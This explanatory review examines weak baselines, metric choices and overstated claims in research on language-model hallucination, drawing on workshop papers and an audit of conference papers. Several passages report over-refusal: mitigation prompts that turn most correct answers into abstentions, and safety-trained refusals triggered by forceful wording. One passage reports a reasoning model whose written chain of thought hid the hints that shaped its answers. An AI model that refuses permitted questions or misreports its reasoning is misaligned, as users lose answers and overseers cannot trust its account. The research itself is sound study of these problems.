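# Weak baselines and overstated results in research on language model hallucination

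## How a paper shows that hallucination has been reduced

In research on language models, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as if it were correct. The model may invent a birthday, a court ruling or a drug dose in a sentence that reads just like a true one. The word came from computer vision, where it first had a more positive meaning, such as filling in missing parts of an image, according to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022).

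Researchers have since proposed many methods for detecting or preventing hallucinations, usually with a table in which the new method beats some older ones. In 2025 and 2026, several groups repeated such comparisons with a simple method added, and some of the gains shrank or disappeared. Which comparison is right in a given case depends largely on how the researchers measured performance.

### What counts as a hallucination

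Suppose a user gives a model an old newspaper article that names Ruiz as director of the city museum, and asks who directs the museum. Ruiz has since retired and Chen has the job. The answer "Ruiz" is faithful because the article supports it, but only "Chen" is factually correct. A method that makes a model stick to its source can therefore raise faithfulness and lower factual correctness on the same question. Huang (2026) opens *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, with a similar case, and adds that the old name becomes the right answer if the user wants to know who holds the post according to the document.

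Researchers do not agree on the vocabulary. Ji and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it cannot be checked against the source, so an extrinsic hallucination may be true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use "extrinsic" for statements that contradict the training data or the outside world. Researchers also disagree about whether "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word for confident errors and classify expressed uncertainty separately, because a hedge, unlike a confident falsehood, warns the reader. Others count a refusal as a hallucination, which can change a result completely, as an example below shows.

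A hallucination detector leaves the answer "Ruiz" unchanged and attaches a score, say 0.8, for how likely it is to be hallucinated. A mitigation method changes the answer, ideally to the correct one, "Chen", but perhaps only to "I don't know". Success at detection therefore does not establish success at mitigation. Huang's review points out that anyone who uses a good detector to claim better answers has to examine the text the model produces after the intervention and check which correct statements the intervention removed.

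### How a model produces an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so it sometimes picks an unlikely token.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, give an example from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Asked whether a picture contains a cell phone, the model assigned a probability of 91.2 percent to "No", the correct answer, and 8.8 percent to "Yes". It answers correctly every time under greedy decoding but is wrong about one time in eleven under sampling, although it processes the image the same way in both cases.

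Activations are the lists of numbers that a language model's layers compute for each token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations, for example to predict whether an answer is false. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs in order to change its output. Difference-in-means, a common method, takes the average activation over examples with some property and subtracts the average over examples without it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, uses the resulting direction both to detect the property, by measuring how far an activation points along it, and to steer, by adding a multiple of it to the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a few active features, which researchers hope to interpret and label.

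### Scoring a detector

Researchers need test answers labelled as correct or hallucinated before they can score a detector. Human labelling is slow, so many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades each answer against a reference answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, which presents a benchmark of short factual questions, uses a judge that grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

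The usual metric for a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector gives a random hallucinated answer a higher score than a random correct one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0. For example, a detector might give three hallucinated answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three correct answers scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each hallucinated answer with each correct one makes nine pairs. The hallucinated answer has the higher score in seven of them, all except 0.6 against 0.7 and 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

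If the judge makes one mistake and marks the correct answer scored 0.7 as hallucinated, four answers carry the hallucinated label and two the correct one. All eight pairs are then in the right order, and AUROC rises to 1.0 even though the detector has not changed. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that labelling errors correlated with the detector's scores bias the ranking of methods, and that more test data does not remove this bias. Errors unrelated to the scores add noise to AUROC without favouring any method.

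Even with perfect labels, an AUROC of 0.78 is modest. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports that published values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. The researchers simulated a model that gets 25 percent of its answers wrong and withholds the ones it is least confident about. With an AUROC of 0.71, the model had to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers to reduce the error rate to 5 percent. The loss was still about 28 percent at 0.85, and it fell below 5 percent only at 0.95 or higher. The exact figures depend on the simulated spread of confidence scores, which the researchers matched to one published plot. But the general lesson, that a detector can do clearly better than chance and still withhold many correct answers, does not depend on the simulation.

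### Scoring a mitigation method

The same trade-off appears when a paper reports a lower hallucination rate. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly. After mitigation, it answers only 50.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 35 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 15 |
| Questions declined | 0 | 50 |
| Errors per question asked | 40% | 15% |
| Errors per answer given | 40% | 30% |

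Errors fall by 25, from 40 to 15, and correct answers also fall by 25. A paper can report that hallucination fell by more than 60 percent if it divides errors by questions asked, or by a quarter if it divides them by answers given. The method did better than declining 50 questions at random, which would have left about 20 errors. The table doesn't show whether it also beat a crude rule such as declining the 50 answers with the lowest probability, which is the more important comparison.

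The result also depends on how refusals are counted. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, uses an LLM judge to sort answers into correct, incorrect and refused, then counts refusals as hallucinations. Under that rule, the mitigation increases hallucinations, from 40 in the first model to 65 in the second.

A reader needs both the hallucination rate and the accuracy, measured on the same questions, because a model can improve either one just by changing how often it answers. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never errs. They also describe how benchmarks encourage guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero.

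Giving up some correct answers to avoid errors can be a good trade-off. OpenAI's explanatory article *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini declined 1 percent of questions and got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent and got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong. The newer model thus had two points fewer correct answers and 49 points fewer errors, a far better trade-off than the one in the table above. Still, more than half of the answers the newer model gave were wrong. The two models were also trained separately, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one method.

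A method that reduces hallucination can also remove many correct answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measures how many correct answers remain after a mitigation prompt. Prompting Qwen3-8B to hedge preserved only 65.2 percent of them. Asking another model, Tulu-3-8B-DPO, to check and correct itself in a second turn changed 407 correct answers into abstentions and preserved 1.9 percent. When the researchers tuned published methods to keep 97 percent of correct answers, the best method removed 8.3 percent of confident errors. The metric in *Do I Really Know?* (2026) includes a count of the questions that the original model answered correctly and the modified model refuses to answer.

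Yona and colleagues argue that many claimed reductions come only from moving along an existing trade-off between avoiding errors and keeping correct answers, as when a developer raises the confidence threshold below which a model refuses to answer. They propose testing whether a new method keeps more correct answers than the old one at the same error rate.

### Weak baselines and cheap comparisons

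A baseline is the simpler or older method that authors compare a new one with. A comparison has a weak baseline when it leaves out a simple method that could explain the reported gain, or runs that method badly. The second fault is harder to notice. For example, authors may try dozens of settings for their own method but write the baseline's prompt in one attempt. Whether a baseline is weak also depends on the paper's claim. Even a famous, complicated method can be a weak baseline if a trivial one would have done better.

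Seven comparisons that take few resources to run recur in the disputes over hallucination research. If a new method still performs better when a paper adds one of them, the result rules out a rival explanation for the improvement.

| Cheap comparison | Rival explanation of the gain |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | The method only made the choice of tokens less random |
| Answer length | The detector mainly separates long answers from short ones |
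| Token probability | The model's ordinary output probabilities already carry the signal |
| Text-only classifier | Correct and hallucinated answers in the test set differ in wording |
| Plain linear probe | Any simple classifier with labelled activations would do as well |
| Better prompt | A written instruction has the same effect |
| Rephrasing the question | The model could already answer, and the first wording failed to bring it out |

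The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer grows. If every token has probability 0.9, a five-token answer has probability 0.59 and a twenty-token answer 0.12, even though the model was equally confident at each step. Perplexity mostly avoids this problem by averaging over tokens. Perplexity and answer length are both computed from text the model has already produced. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) sorts detectors by how much computation they need, and puts these two in the group that needs one pass through the model. Semantic entropy is in the group that needs more, because it samples several answers to the same question, uses a second model to group them by meaning, and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. A detector that needs ten extra answers per question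 should outperform one that needs none.

The text-only classifier and the linear probe test claims about a model's inner workings. For the classifier, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compare the words of the hallucinated answer with those of the reference answer, without using the model. If the words alone separate the classes, a high score for a detector that reads activations proves little, because the activations encode the wording too. The detector may not rely on wording, but the test set can't show whether it does. For the probe, they run the question and answer through the model, average the activations over the answer's tokens at chosen layers, and fit a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of those averages into a probability. The probe learns from labelled examples, while many rival detectors use no labels, so the probe has an advantage in the comparison.

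Rephrasing is the least familiar item. Kim and colleagues put each failed question to the model again in up to 30 paraphrases that add no hints, and also vary the instructions and the decoding. If any version produces the correct answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation, and fixing it probably requires outside knowledge or retraining. The labels stop changing much after about ten paraphrases. Counting a single correct answer is a generous standard, because more attempts give the model more chances to guess correctly. For the median semantic illusion, only 17 percent of the paraphrases produced the correct answer with one model and 13 percent with the other, and a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which paraphrases worked. The test is useful for checking a claim that a model lacks a fact, but rephrasing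 is an incomplete remedy.

A control is a stricter test than a baseline because it keeps a method's side effects and removes its supposed active part. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study methods that correct token scores by a calculated amount, and they replace the correction with random noise of similar size. If the noise works as well as the correction, the calculation did not cause the improvement. The equivalent control for steering is a push of the same strength in a random direction.

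Re-evaluations can also be unfair if they run the new method badly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench did this with sparse autoencoders, and they report much better steering when they select and label the features with a supervised procedure. Likewise, a missing baseline leaves a claim unproved but doesn't refute it.

### Short-format papers

Much hallucination research appears in short formats such as workshop papers, conference short papers, and papers in student or tiny-paper tracks. A workshop is a small meeting, usually a day long, attached to a large conference such as NeurIPS or ICLR. Its organisers recruit their own reviewers and often ask for papers of around four pages, though some accept eight or nine. Many workshops don't publish formal proceedings, so authors can submit a fuller version to a conference later.

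Short papers at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, run to four pages of content, compared with eight for long papers. They go through the same reviewing system and appear in the official proceedings. Student research workshops often offer mentoring before submission. The Tiny Papers track that ICLR introduced in 2023 set a limit of two pages.

Workshop reviews tend to be quicker and lighter than conference reviews, and many workshops have no rebuttal. At conferences, authors use the rebuttal to reply to reviewers, and they often run a comparison that a reviewer found missing. Page limits are a weak reason to leave out a greedy-decoding result, because it takes up one row of a table and most venues allow appendices.

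## What short and workshop papers compare their methods with

Some workshops accept unfinished research. CHOMPS (2025), a workshop on hallucination in Mumbai in December 2025, invited archival papers on new research, which go into the published proceedings, and non-archival papers on work in progress and early results. Either kind could run to eight pages, or four for a short paper, with an extra page after acceptance to respond to reviewers. BlackboxNLP (2025), a workshop on the inner workings of language models, also separates completed research from extended abstracts. A missing baseline is easier to excuse in a non-archival paper, whose authors may still be deciding what to test, than in an archival paper, which reports finished results and which later researchers cite like any other publication.

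Workshop reviewers reject some papers. UncertaiNLP (2025), a workshop on uncertainty in language processing, accepted 27 of 50 submissions. According to the *Proceedings of the Fifth Workshop on Scholarly Document Processing* (2025), that workshop accepted 11 of 26 research-track submissions. It also accepted 18 reports from shared tasks, competitions in which the organisers supply the data and scoring and teams submit systems.

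### Eleven workshop papers

Eleven workshop papers from 2025 and 2026 show some of what authors compare their methods with. Five come from the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Confabulation, Hallucinations and Overgeneration* (CHOMPS, 2025) and are the only papers in that volume that propose a detector. *Better Together* (Kletz, Mitrovic and colleagues) tests how well small open models can locate factual errors in a text. *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs* (Azachi, Eliyahu and colleagues) trains simple classifiers on the token probabilities of models that describe images. The other three describe entries to SHROOM-CAP, a shared task on mistakes in model-written text about scientific publications. They are *SmurfCat at SHROOM-CAP* (Ionov, Nikolaev and colleagues), *Scalar_NITK at SHROOM-CAP* (Anjali R) and *"AGI" team at SHROOM-CAP* (Rathwa, Mishra and Malviya).

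In Mu-SHROOM, a shared task at the SemEval-2025 workshop, systems mark the hallucinated characters in an answer. Four papers describe entries to it: *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Bala, Abubakar and colleagues, 2025), *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025), *LCTeam at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) and *MALTO at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Savelli, Koudounas and Giobergia, 2025). Yamada and Arase (2025) presented a small trained classifier at the ACL student workshop. In *The First Token Knows*, written for the TRUST-AI workshop in Bremen, Gabriel and Wang (2026) score a model's confidence from the start of its answer.

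| Paper | Headline result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Kletz and colleagues | Voting across small models looks promising | The same models and prompts used singly |
| Azachi and colleagues | Simple classifiers perform about as well as strong vision-language models | Those models used as judges |
| Ionov and colleagues | Trained language-model judges do best | The team's other detectors |
| Anjali R | No score in the abstract | No comparison in the abstract |
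| Rathwa and colleagues | 2nd in one language, 4th to 6th in eight | Other teams |
| Bala and colleagues | 42nd and 24th | Other teams |
| Hong, Markchom and colleagues | Average overlap with human marking of 0.53 | The team's other entries |
| *LCTeam at SemEval-2025 Task 3* | 2nd in Chinese, top ten in seven other languages | Other teams |
| Savelli and colleagues | "Effectiveness" of the method | "Existing baselines" |
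| Yamada and Arase | Better detection than GPT-4o | GPT-4o with a prompt |
| Gabriel and Wang | Mean AUROC of 0.820 | Agreement among ten samples, at 0.793 |

These papers show what some authors do, but not how common it is. Only the CHOMPS papers form a complete set, and the table has no papers from workshops at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML.

In a shared task, each team runs its own system on the same test data, so nobody can make a rival look bad by running it carelessly. But the ranking compares whole systems, and a system may win because of a part that its authors didn't invent. For example, a results table by Hong, Markchom and colleagues includes two of their Arabic entries that used the same rules for extracting keywords and the same Wikipedia lookups. The entry that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo had an intersection over union of 0.38, while the one that ran on GPT-4o had 0.54. This score is the number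 of characters marked by both the system and the annotators, divided by the number marked by either. The table lists no other difference between the two entries, so most of the gain probably came from OpenAI's better model.

Ranks can also be weaker evidence than authors claim. Rathwa and colleagues combined five datasets into a balanced training set of 124,821 examples, fine-tuned a standard classifier on it, and concluded that curating data can significantly outperform changes to model architecture. Their system placed second in Gujarati at SHROOM-CAP, and its other results included fourth to sixth place. The organisers counted five participating teams, so fourth to sixth place is near the bottom if the table ranks teams. The Gujarati result was an F1 score of 0.51, where a coin flip would score 0.50 on a balanced test set. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged items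 that really are errors, and recall, the share of errors that the system flags. To show that the data made the difference, the team would need to train the same classifier on the original, smaller dataset and compare the results.

Small differences in rank mean even less when annotators disagree about the right answer. Mu-SHROOM's organisers report high disagreement over which spans of text were hallucinated (Vazquez et al., 2025).

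Outside the shared tasks, Azachi and colleagues chose a demanding comparison, testing whether classifiers that need little compute could match large models acting as judges. They collected 1,400 statements by vision-language models and had people label each one. The classifiers did about as well as the judges, and combining them with the judges' scores worked better than either alone. Detection also improved when they added probabilities computed from the text without the image. Some hallucinated statements in their data may therefore be recognisable from the wording, which a text-only classifier would test directly.

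Yamada and Arase train a RoBERTa classifier, a small model by current standards, to place faithful outputs close to their source text and hallucinated ones far from it. Their headline result, that the classifier outperforms prompted GPT-4o, is less informative because the classifier has also learned from labelled examples of the task. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the new training objective from the effect of training on the task. The same classifier trained without the new objective is a better baseline, and the abstract's wording suggests that the method outperforms that too.

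### Four papers in more detail

Gabriel and Wang's paper is worth examining in full, and three papers outside the confirmed workshop sample are useful contrasts. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compares six detectors on small models. *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (Cheung, 2025) checks answers about a company's staff handbook. *Tone Matters* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies how the wording of a request affects hallucination about images. None of the three names a venue on its first page. *HalluScan* is laid out like a journal article and is far longer than a workshop paper.

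| | Gabriel and Wang | Cherif | Cheung | Hong, Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | AUROC 0.820 against 0.793 | Best detector reaches AUROC 0.688 | F1 about 10% higher | Hallucination does not rise steadily with pressure |
| Baselines | Three kinds of word-for-word agreement, agreement in meaning, stated confidence | Random, always-positive and majority guesses | ChatGPT, a check of the whole response, each small model alone | Milder versions of the prompt |
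| Cheap comparisons left out | Sequence likelihood, P(True), answer length | Guessing from the dataset, token probability | Calling every response correct | The same question at every level |
| Models and test items | 3 models, 2,000 questions | 4 models, 150 questions | 2 small models, just over 100 question sets | 3 models, 600 images |
| Uncertainty | Bootstrap intervals and paired tests | Bootstrap intervals, one run | One F1 score per method, at its best threshold | One response per image and prompt, no intervals |
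| Claim about mechanism | The first token already shows most of the uncertainty | Small models vary less when they are wrong | Mixed true and false content confuses a checker | Aggressive wording sets off refusals |
| Limits admitted | Short English answers, 7–8B models, possible judge bias | Small models and samples, automatic labels, uneven classes | Labels cover whole responses, not sentences | No limitations section |

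### Confidence in the first token

Gabriel and Wang suspected that much of the information researchers get from sampling several answers is already available when the model starts its first answer. For example, when asked who wrote *Hamlet*, a model will put nearly all its probability on one first token if it has learned the answer, but will spread it over several names if it is guessing.

Their method needs one answer, produced by greedy decoding. It skips spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:" to find the first token with content. It then takes the 100 most probable tokens at that position and rescales their probabilities p₁ to p₁₀₀ so that they add up to 1. The confidence score φ is computed from the entropy H, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

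H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

φ = 1 − H / log 100

If one token has all the probability, H is 0 and φ is 1. If all 100 tokens are equally likely, φ is 0. Two equally likely tokens give a φ of 0.85 and ten give 0.5, so a model that splits its probability evenly between two names still gets a fairly high score. This doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, but it would mislead anyone who read φ as a probability of being right.

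The main baseline, which the researchers call semantic agreement, samples ten more answers and groups them by meaning with a second model, as semantic entropy does. The score is the share of samples in the same group as the greedy answer. Simpler baselines count the samples that match the greedy answer word for word, in full or in the first one or three words. The last baseline prompts the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100.

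The researchers tested three models on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of short factual questions. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged whether the answers were correct. The p-values below come from redrawing the questions at random 1,000 times and counting how often the first-token score did not beat semantic agreement.

| Questions and model | First token | Semantic agreement | Full-text agreement | Stated confidence | p-value |
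|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.866 | 0.632 | 0.082 |
| PopQA, Mistral-7B | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.778 | 0.701 | <0.001 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.782 | 0.008 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.769 | 0.614 | 0.105 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.718 | 0.696 | 0.416 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.758 | 0.774 | 0.014 |
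| Mean | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.791 | 0.700 | |

The gain over semantic agreement is significant in three of the six cases, so Gabriel and Wang claim only that their score matches semantic agreement. The tests are one-sided and uncorrected. Correcting for six tests would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, and only Mistral on PopQA would then be clearly significant, with Qwen on PopQA borderline. But a tie is enough for the paper's argument, because the first-token score needs about one eleventh of the generation and no second model.

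The table also includes a result that the paper does not emphasize. Checking whether samples match word for word has a mean AUROC of 0.791, compared with 0.793 for grouping them by meaning. The extra model that compares meanings therefore adds almost nothing on short factual answers. It may well be useful for longer answers, where the same thing can be said in many ways.

Some of the first-token score's lead may come from its finer resolution. Agreement among ten samples can take only eleven values, from none to all ten, so many questions end up tied, and AUROC counts a tie as half a win. The first-token score doesn't have this limit. The researchers could check how much this matters by drawing 50 or 100 samples for a subset of the questions.

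Gabriel and Wang also test whether semantic agreement adds anything to the first-token score. The two scores have an average correlation of 0.67, and a logistic regression that uses both has an AUROC 0.021 higher than the first-token score alone. They call this gain marginal, but it is nearly as large as their own method's 0.027 lead over semantic agreement. With Mistral on TriviaQA, the gain is 0.045. The first token seems to capture much of what sampling reveals, but sampling still adds some information.

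The correlation between first-token confidence and answer length ranges from −0.11 to −0.25. After the researchers control for whether the answer is correct, it almost disappears on PopQA but stays near −0.18 for two models on TriviaQA. The score is therefore unlikely to merely reflect length, but we still don't know how well length alone would have performed.

Gabriel and Wang acknowledge leaving out two baselines that take little compute. Sequence likelihood is the probability of the whole answer. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. Without sequence likelihood, the paper can show that one pass is as good as eleven, but not that the first token is especially informative. The rest of the answer might carry the same signal or a better one. The probability of the most likely first token, without the entropy formula, would also be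 a useful baseline.

They also warn that a Qwen judge may favour answers from a Qwen model, and two of the three significant gains are for Qwen. Such a bias could explain those gains only if it correlated more with first-token confidence than with agreement, which is possible but not obvious. Human labels for a few hundred answers would settle whether the bias explains the gains.

None of this undermines the paper's recommendation to report first-token confidence before claiming a gain from sampling. The authors limit that advice to short factual answers and note that the score will miss errors a model makes confidently.

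### A benchmark whose only baselines are guesses

Cherif tests six published kinds of detector on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answers 50 questions from each of three datasets, for a total of 600 answers. The baselines are a detector that assigns random scores, one that flags every answer, and one that always picks the more common class. Random scores have an AUROC of 0.5, and so do the other two baselines, because they give every answer the same score. Any detector that ranks answers even slightly better than chance therefore beats all three.

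The best of the six is self-evaluation, in which the model rates its own claims, with an AUROC of 0.688 over all 600 answers. The counts in the paper allow a more informative baseline, which scores each answer only by the dataset its question came from. The models hallucinated on 186 of 200 answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, on 148 of 200 answers to Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, and on only 5 of 200 answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Giving every TruthfulQA answer a 3, every Natural Questions answer a 2 and every ARC answer a 1 yields an AUROC of about 0.91.

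That rule cannot separate a good answer from a bad one to the same kind of question, so nobody would deploy it. But it shows that an AUROC pooled over these datasets mostly measures whether a detector can tell the datasets apart. Cherif notes that hallucination rates differ 37-fold between the datasets and recommends setting thresholds separately, but still uses the pooled figure to name self-evaluation as the default.

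Within individual datasets, however, self-consistency, which measures agreement among five samples, beats self-evaluation on Natural Questions (AUROC 0.64 against 0.56) and ARC (0.93 against 0.72), and loses narrowly on TruthfulQA (0.68 against 0.71). The 0.93 is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five hallucinated ARC answers came from one model, SmolLM2. A rule that flags every SmolLM2 answer and none from the other three models has an AUROC of 0.88. Among SmolLM2's answers alone, self-consistency scores 0.78, based on those five errors.

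Cherif also found that three detectors scored correct answers higher than hallucinated ones, and reversed their scores before reporting the results. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of 0.4 into 0.6, so choosing the direction after seeing the labels can make a detector with no signal look useful. It can also lower the AUROC. A detector that checks claims against retrieved documents has a pooled AUROC of 0.454 after reversal, which means it had 0.546 before.

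The explanation for the reversal has a similar problem. Cherif suggests that semantic entropy fails on small models because they repeat the same popular misconception when they are wrong and vary their phrasing when they are right. This should happen most on TruthfulQA. But semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.45 there after reversal, which means it had 0.55 before and was working in the expected direction. With only 14 correct answers in that dataset, neither figure is far enough from chance to support the explanation.

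Cherif also proposes a router that sends easy questions to a cheap detector and risky ones to an expensive one, estimates its AUROC at 0.634, and says it cuts cost by a factor of 1.7. The AUROC estimate is an average of the three detectors' separate scores (0.584, 0.638 and 0.688), weighted by the share of questions each receives (40, 25 and 35 percent). A router that assigned questions at random in the same proportions would get the same estimate at the same cost. The paper therefore has no evidence that its routing helps, as a comparison with random routing would have shown.

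The significance test for HalluScore, a composite quality metric that Cherif proposes, should also be rechecked. On the 180 held-out answers, 30 percent of the data, HalluScore's correlation with an automatic measure of answer quality is 0.103, with a reported p-value of 0.04. With 180 answers, this correlation would normally have a p-value of about 0.17.

Cherif reports the class counts, the intervals and the small number of ARC errors, which lets readers run these checks. The paper also had plenty of room to include better baselines.

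### A staff handbook and a set of unreadable images

Cheung wanted to check a chatbot's answers about company rules without paying for a large model. The method splits an answer into sentences and gives two small models, Qwen2 and MiniCPM, each sentence along with the question and the relevant passage from the handbook of Lane Crawford, a retailer. Each model gives a probability that the sentence is right. The method puts the two models' scores on a common scale, averages them for each sentence, and combines the sentence scores with a harmonic mean, so one low score pulls down the score of the whole answer.

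The test data has over 100 questions, each with a correct, a partly correct and a wrong response. Every method separates correct responses from wrong ones well, with F1 scores of at least 0.89. Partly correct responses are harder, and the new method scores 0.81 on them. Cheung reports this as 11 percent better than ChatGPT and 6.6 percent better than Qwen2 checking the whole response at once.

These comparisons are sensible because they separate the effect of splitting the answer from that of using two models, which most of the shared-task entries above do not attempt. However, they omit the trivial baseline of accepting every response. Because the test pairs each correct response with a partly correct one, that baseline has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. ChatGPT's score works out at 0.70 to 0.73, depending on whether the 11 percent is in points or relative. That is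 only slightly better than accepting everything, so beating ChatGPT is less impressive than it sounds. Cheung also picks the threshold that gives each method its highest F1 on the test data, which inflates every method's score. With about 100 questions from one handbook, a lead of a few points over the whole-response check could easily shrink on another company's documents.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues studied how forceful prompts affect hallucination and did not propose a detector. They generated 600 images in which a key detail is missing or illegible, such as the name on a badge, and asked three vision-language models about that detail in five increasingly forceful ways. Any specific answer is a hallucination, which avoids the usual arguments over labels. Hallucination rose sharply from the first level to the second, then changed unevenly, dropping at some higher level for each model. The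 researchers suggest that forceful language triggers refusals learned in safety training.

The prompts vary in more than tone. At the first level, the model has to say yes or no to whether the name is clearly visible, and at the second it has to try to transcribe the name. One word can correctly answer the first question, but the second asks for content that does not exist, so the jump between them may come from the change of task. In the printed examples, the most forceful prompt for pictures of clocks mistakenly asks for "the name on the clock", while the milder ones ask for the time. This could partly explain any difference between the last two levels.

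A cleaner design would keep the transcription request fixed and add only the forceful wording. The researchers would also need to know how much the rates vary by chance, since they drew one random response per image and prompt. For a rate near 50 percent, 600 responses give a margin of about four points either way. The experiment shows that the way people ask affects how often these models invent details, but it doesn't separate the effect of tone from that of the task, and it doesn't test the safety-training explanation.

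### Are workshop papers worse than conference papers?

No published study appears to compare the baselines in workshop papers with those in conference papers. The nearest evidence is about carelessness with citations. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched 17,842 papers from six language-processing conferences and their workshops for references to works that do not exist. They compared the cited titles with databases, then checked by hand the 2,950 papers with suspicious references.

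In 2025, they found at least one such reference in 4.0 percent of workshop papers, 1.9 percent of main-conference papers and 2.2 percent of papers in Findings, a companion publication to the main conference. At ACL in the summer, the rates were 3.8 percent for workshops and 0.8 percent for the main conference. By EMNLP in November, both rates had risen, to 5.3 and 3.3 percent, and the gap had narrowed. The counts are lower bounds because the search covered mainly references that mention an ACL venue or a preprint.

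Fabricated references suggest that authors and reviewers did not check a paper closely. Authors in a hurry might also leave out a baseline, but that link is only a guess. The search found no fabricated references in about 96 percent of the workshop papers, and a paper with a perfect bibliography can still have a weak comparison. A wrong reference also does not prove that a language model wrote it. Cherif, for example, credits a benchmark called HalluLens to Wu, Zhang and Chen, but Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) wrote the ACL paper of that name. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors can copy such errors from citation databases.

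The argument for workshops and short papers is that they publish work that has trouble finding a place elsewhere. Bala and colleagues trained a detector on 400 synthetic examples, came 42nd and 24th, and described their results as modest. A main conference would be unlikely to accept that paper, but other teams with little data can learn from it what not to expect. These venues also publish critiques, such as the ACL short paper proving that labelling errors can bias the ranking of detectors. At CHOMPS, *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers) gave a reasoning model 445 puzzles, some with hints. The model mentioned a strong harmful hint in 94.6 percent of cases and helpful hints in under 2 percent, so its written reasoning was a poor guide to what had influenced the answer.

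How much a missing baseline matters depends on what the paper claims. Bala and colleagues claim almost nothing, so an extra comparison would change little. Rathwa and colleagues make a general claim about data and architecture, and they need the controls to support it. Workshop papers can also supply comparisons that other research lacks. Gabriel and Wang have published their code, so anyone proposing a detector that samples ten answers can now compare it with one that uses a single token.

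## An audit of 91 full conference papers

Kim and colleagues checked 91 papers from five leading conferences for one of the easy comparisons that short papers leave out, rephrasing the question. Most of the papers that called for outside knowledge did not include it, even though full conference papers have more pages than workshop papers and face tougher reviewers. But many of those papers introduce benchmarks or detectors, which don't need a rephrasing baseline, so the omission is less damning than it sounds.

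### What the audit counted

The papers date from 2021 to 2025 and come from the main machine-learning conferences (ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR) and two language-processing conferences (ACL and EMNLP). Kim and colleagues selected papers that work with text and have "hallucination" in the title. At least two of the 91 are ACL short papers. The list also seems to have gaps. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, EMNLP 2024) fits the rule but is missing.

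Kim and colleagues then answered four questions about each paper.

| Question | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| How do the authors define hallucination? | Confident error 32, any factual error 36, output unfaithful to a source 19, self-contradiction 4 |
| Do they separate it from uncertainty? | Yes or partly 25, use uncertainty as a proxy 11, treat all wrong outputs alike 55 |
| Can errors fall without new knowledge? | Yes 43, no or only partly 48 |
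| Do they test rephrased prompts? | Yes 41, no or not applicable 50 |

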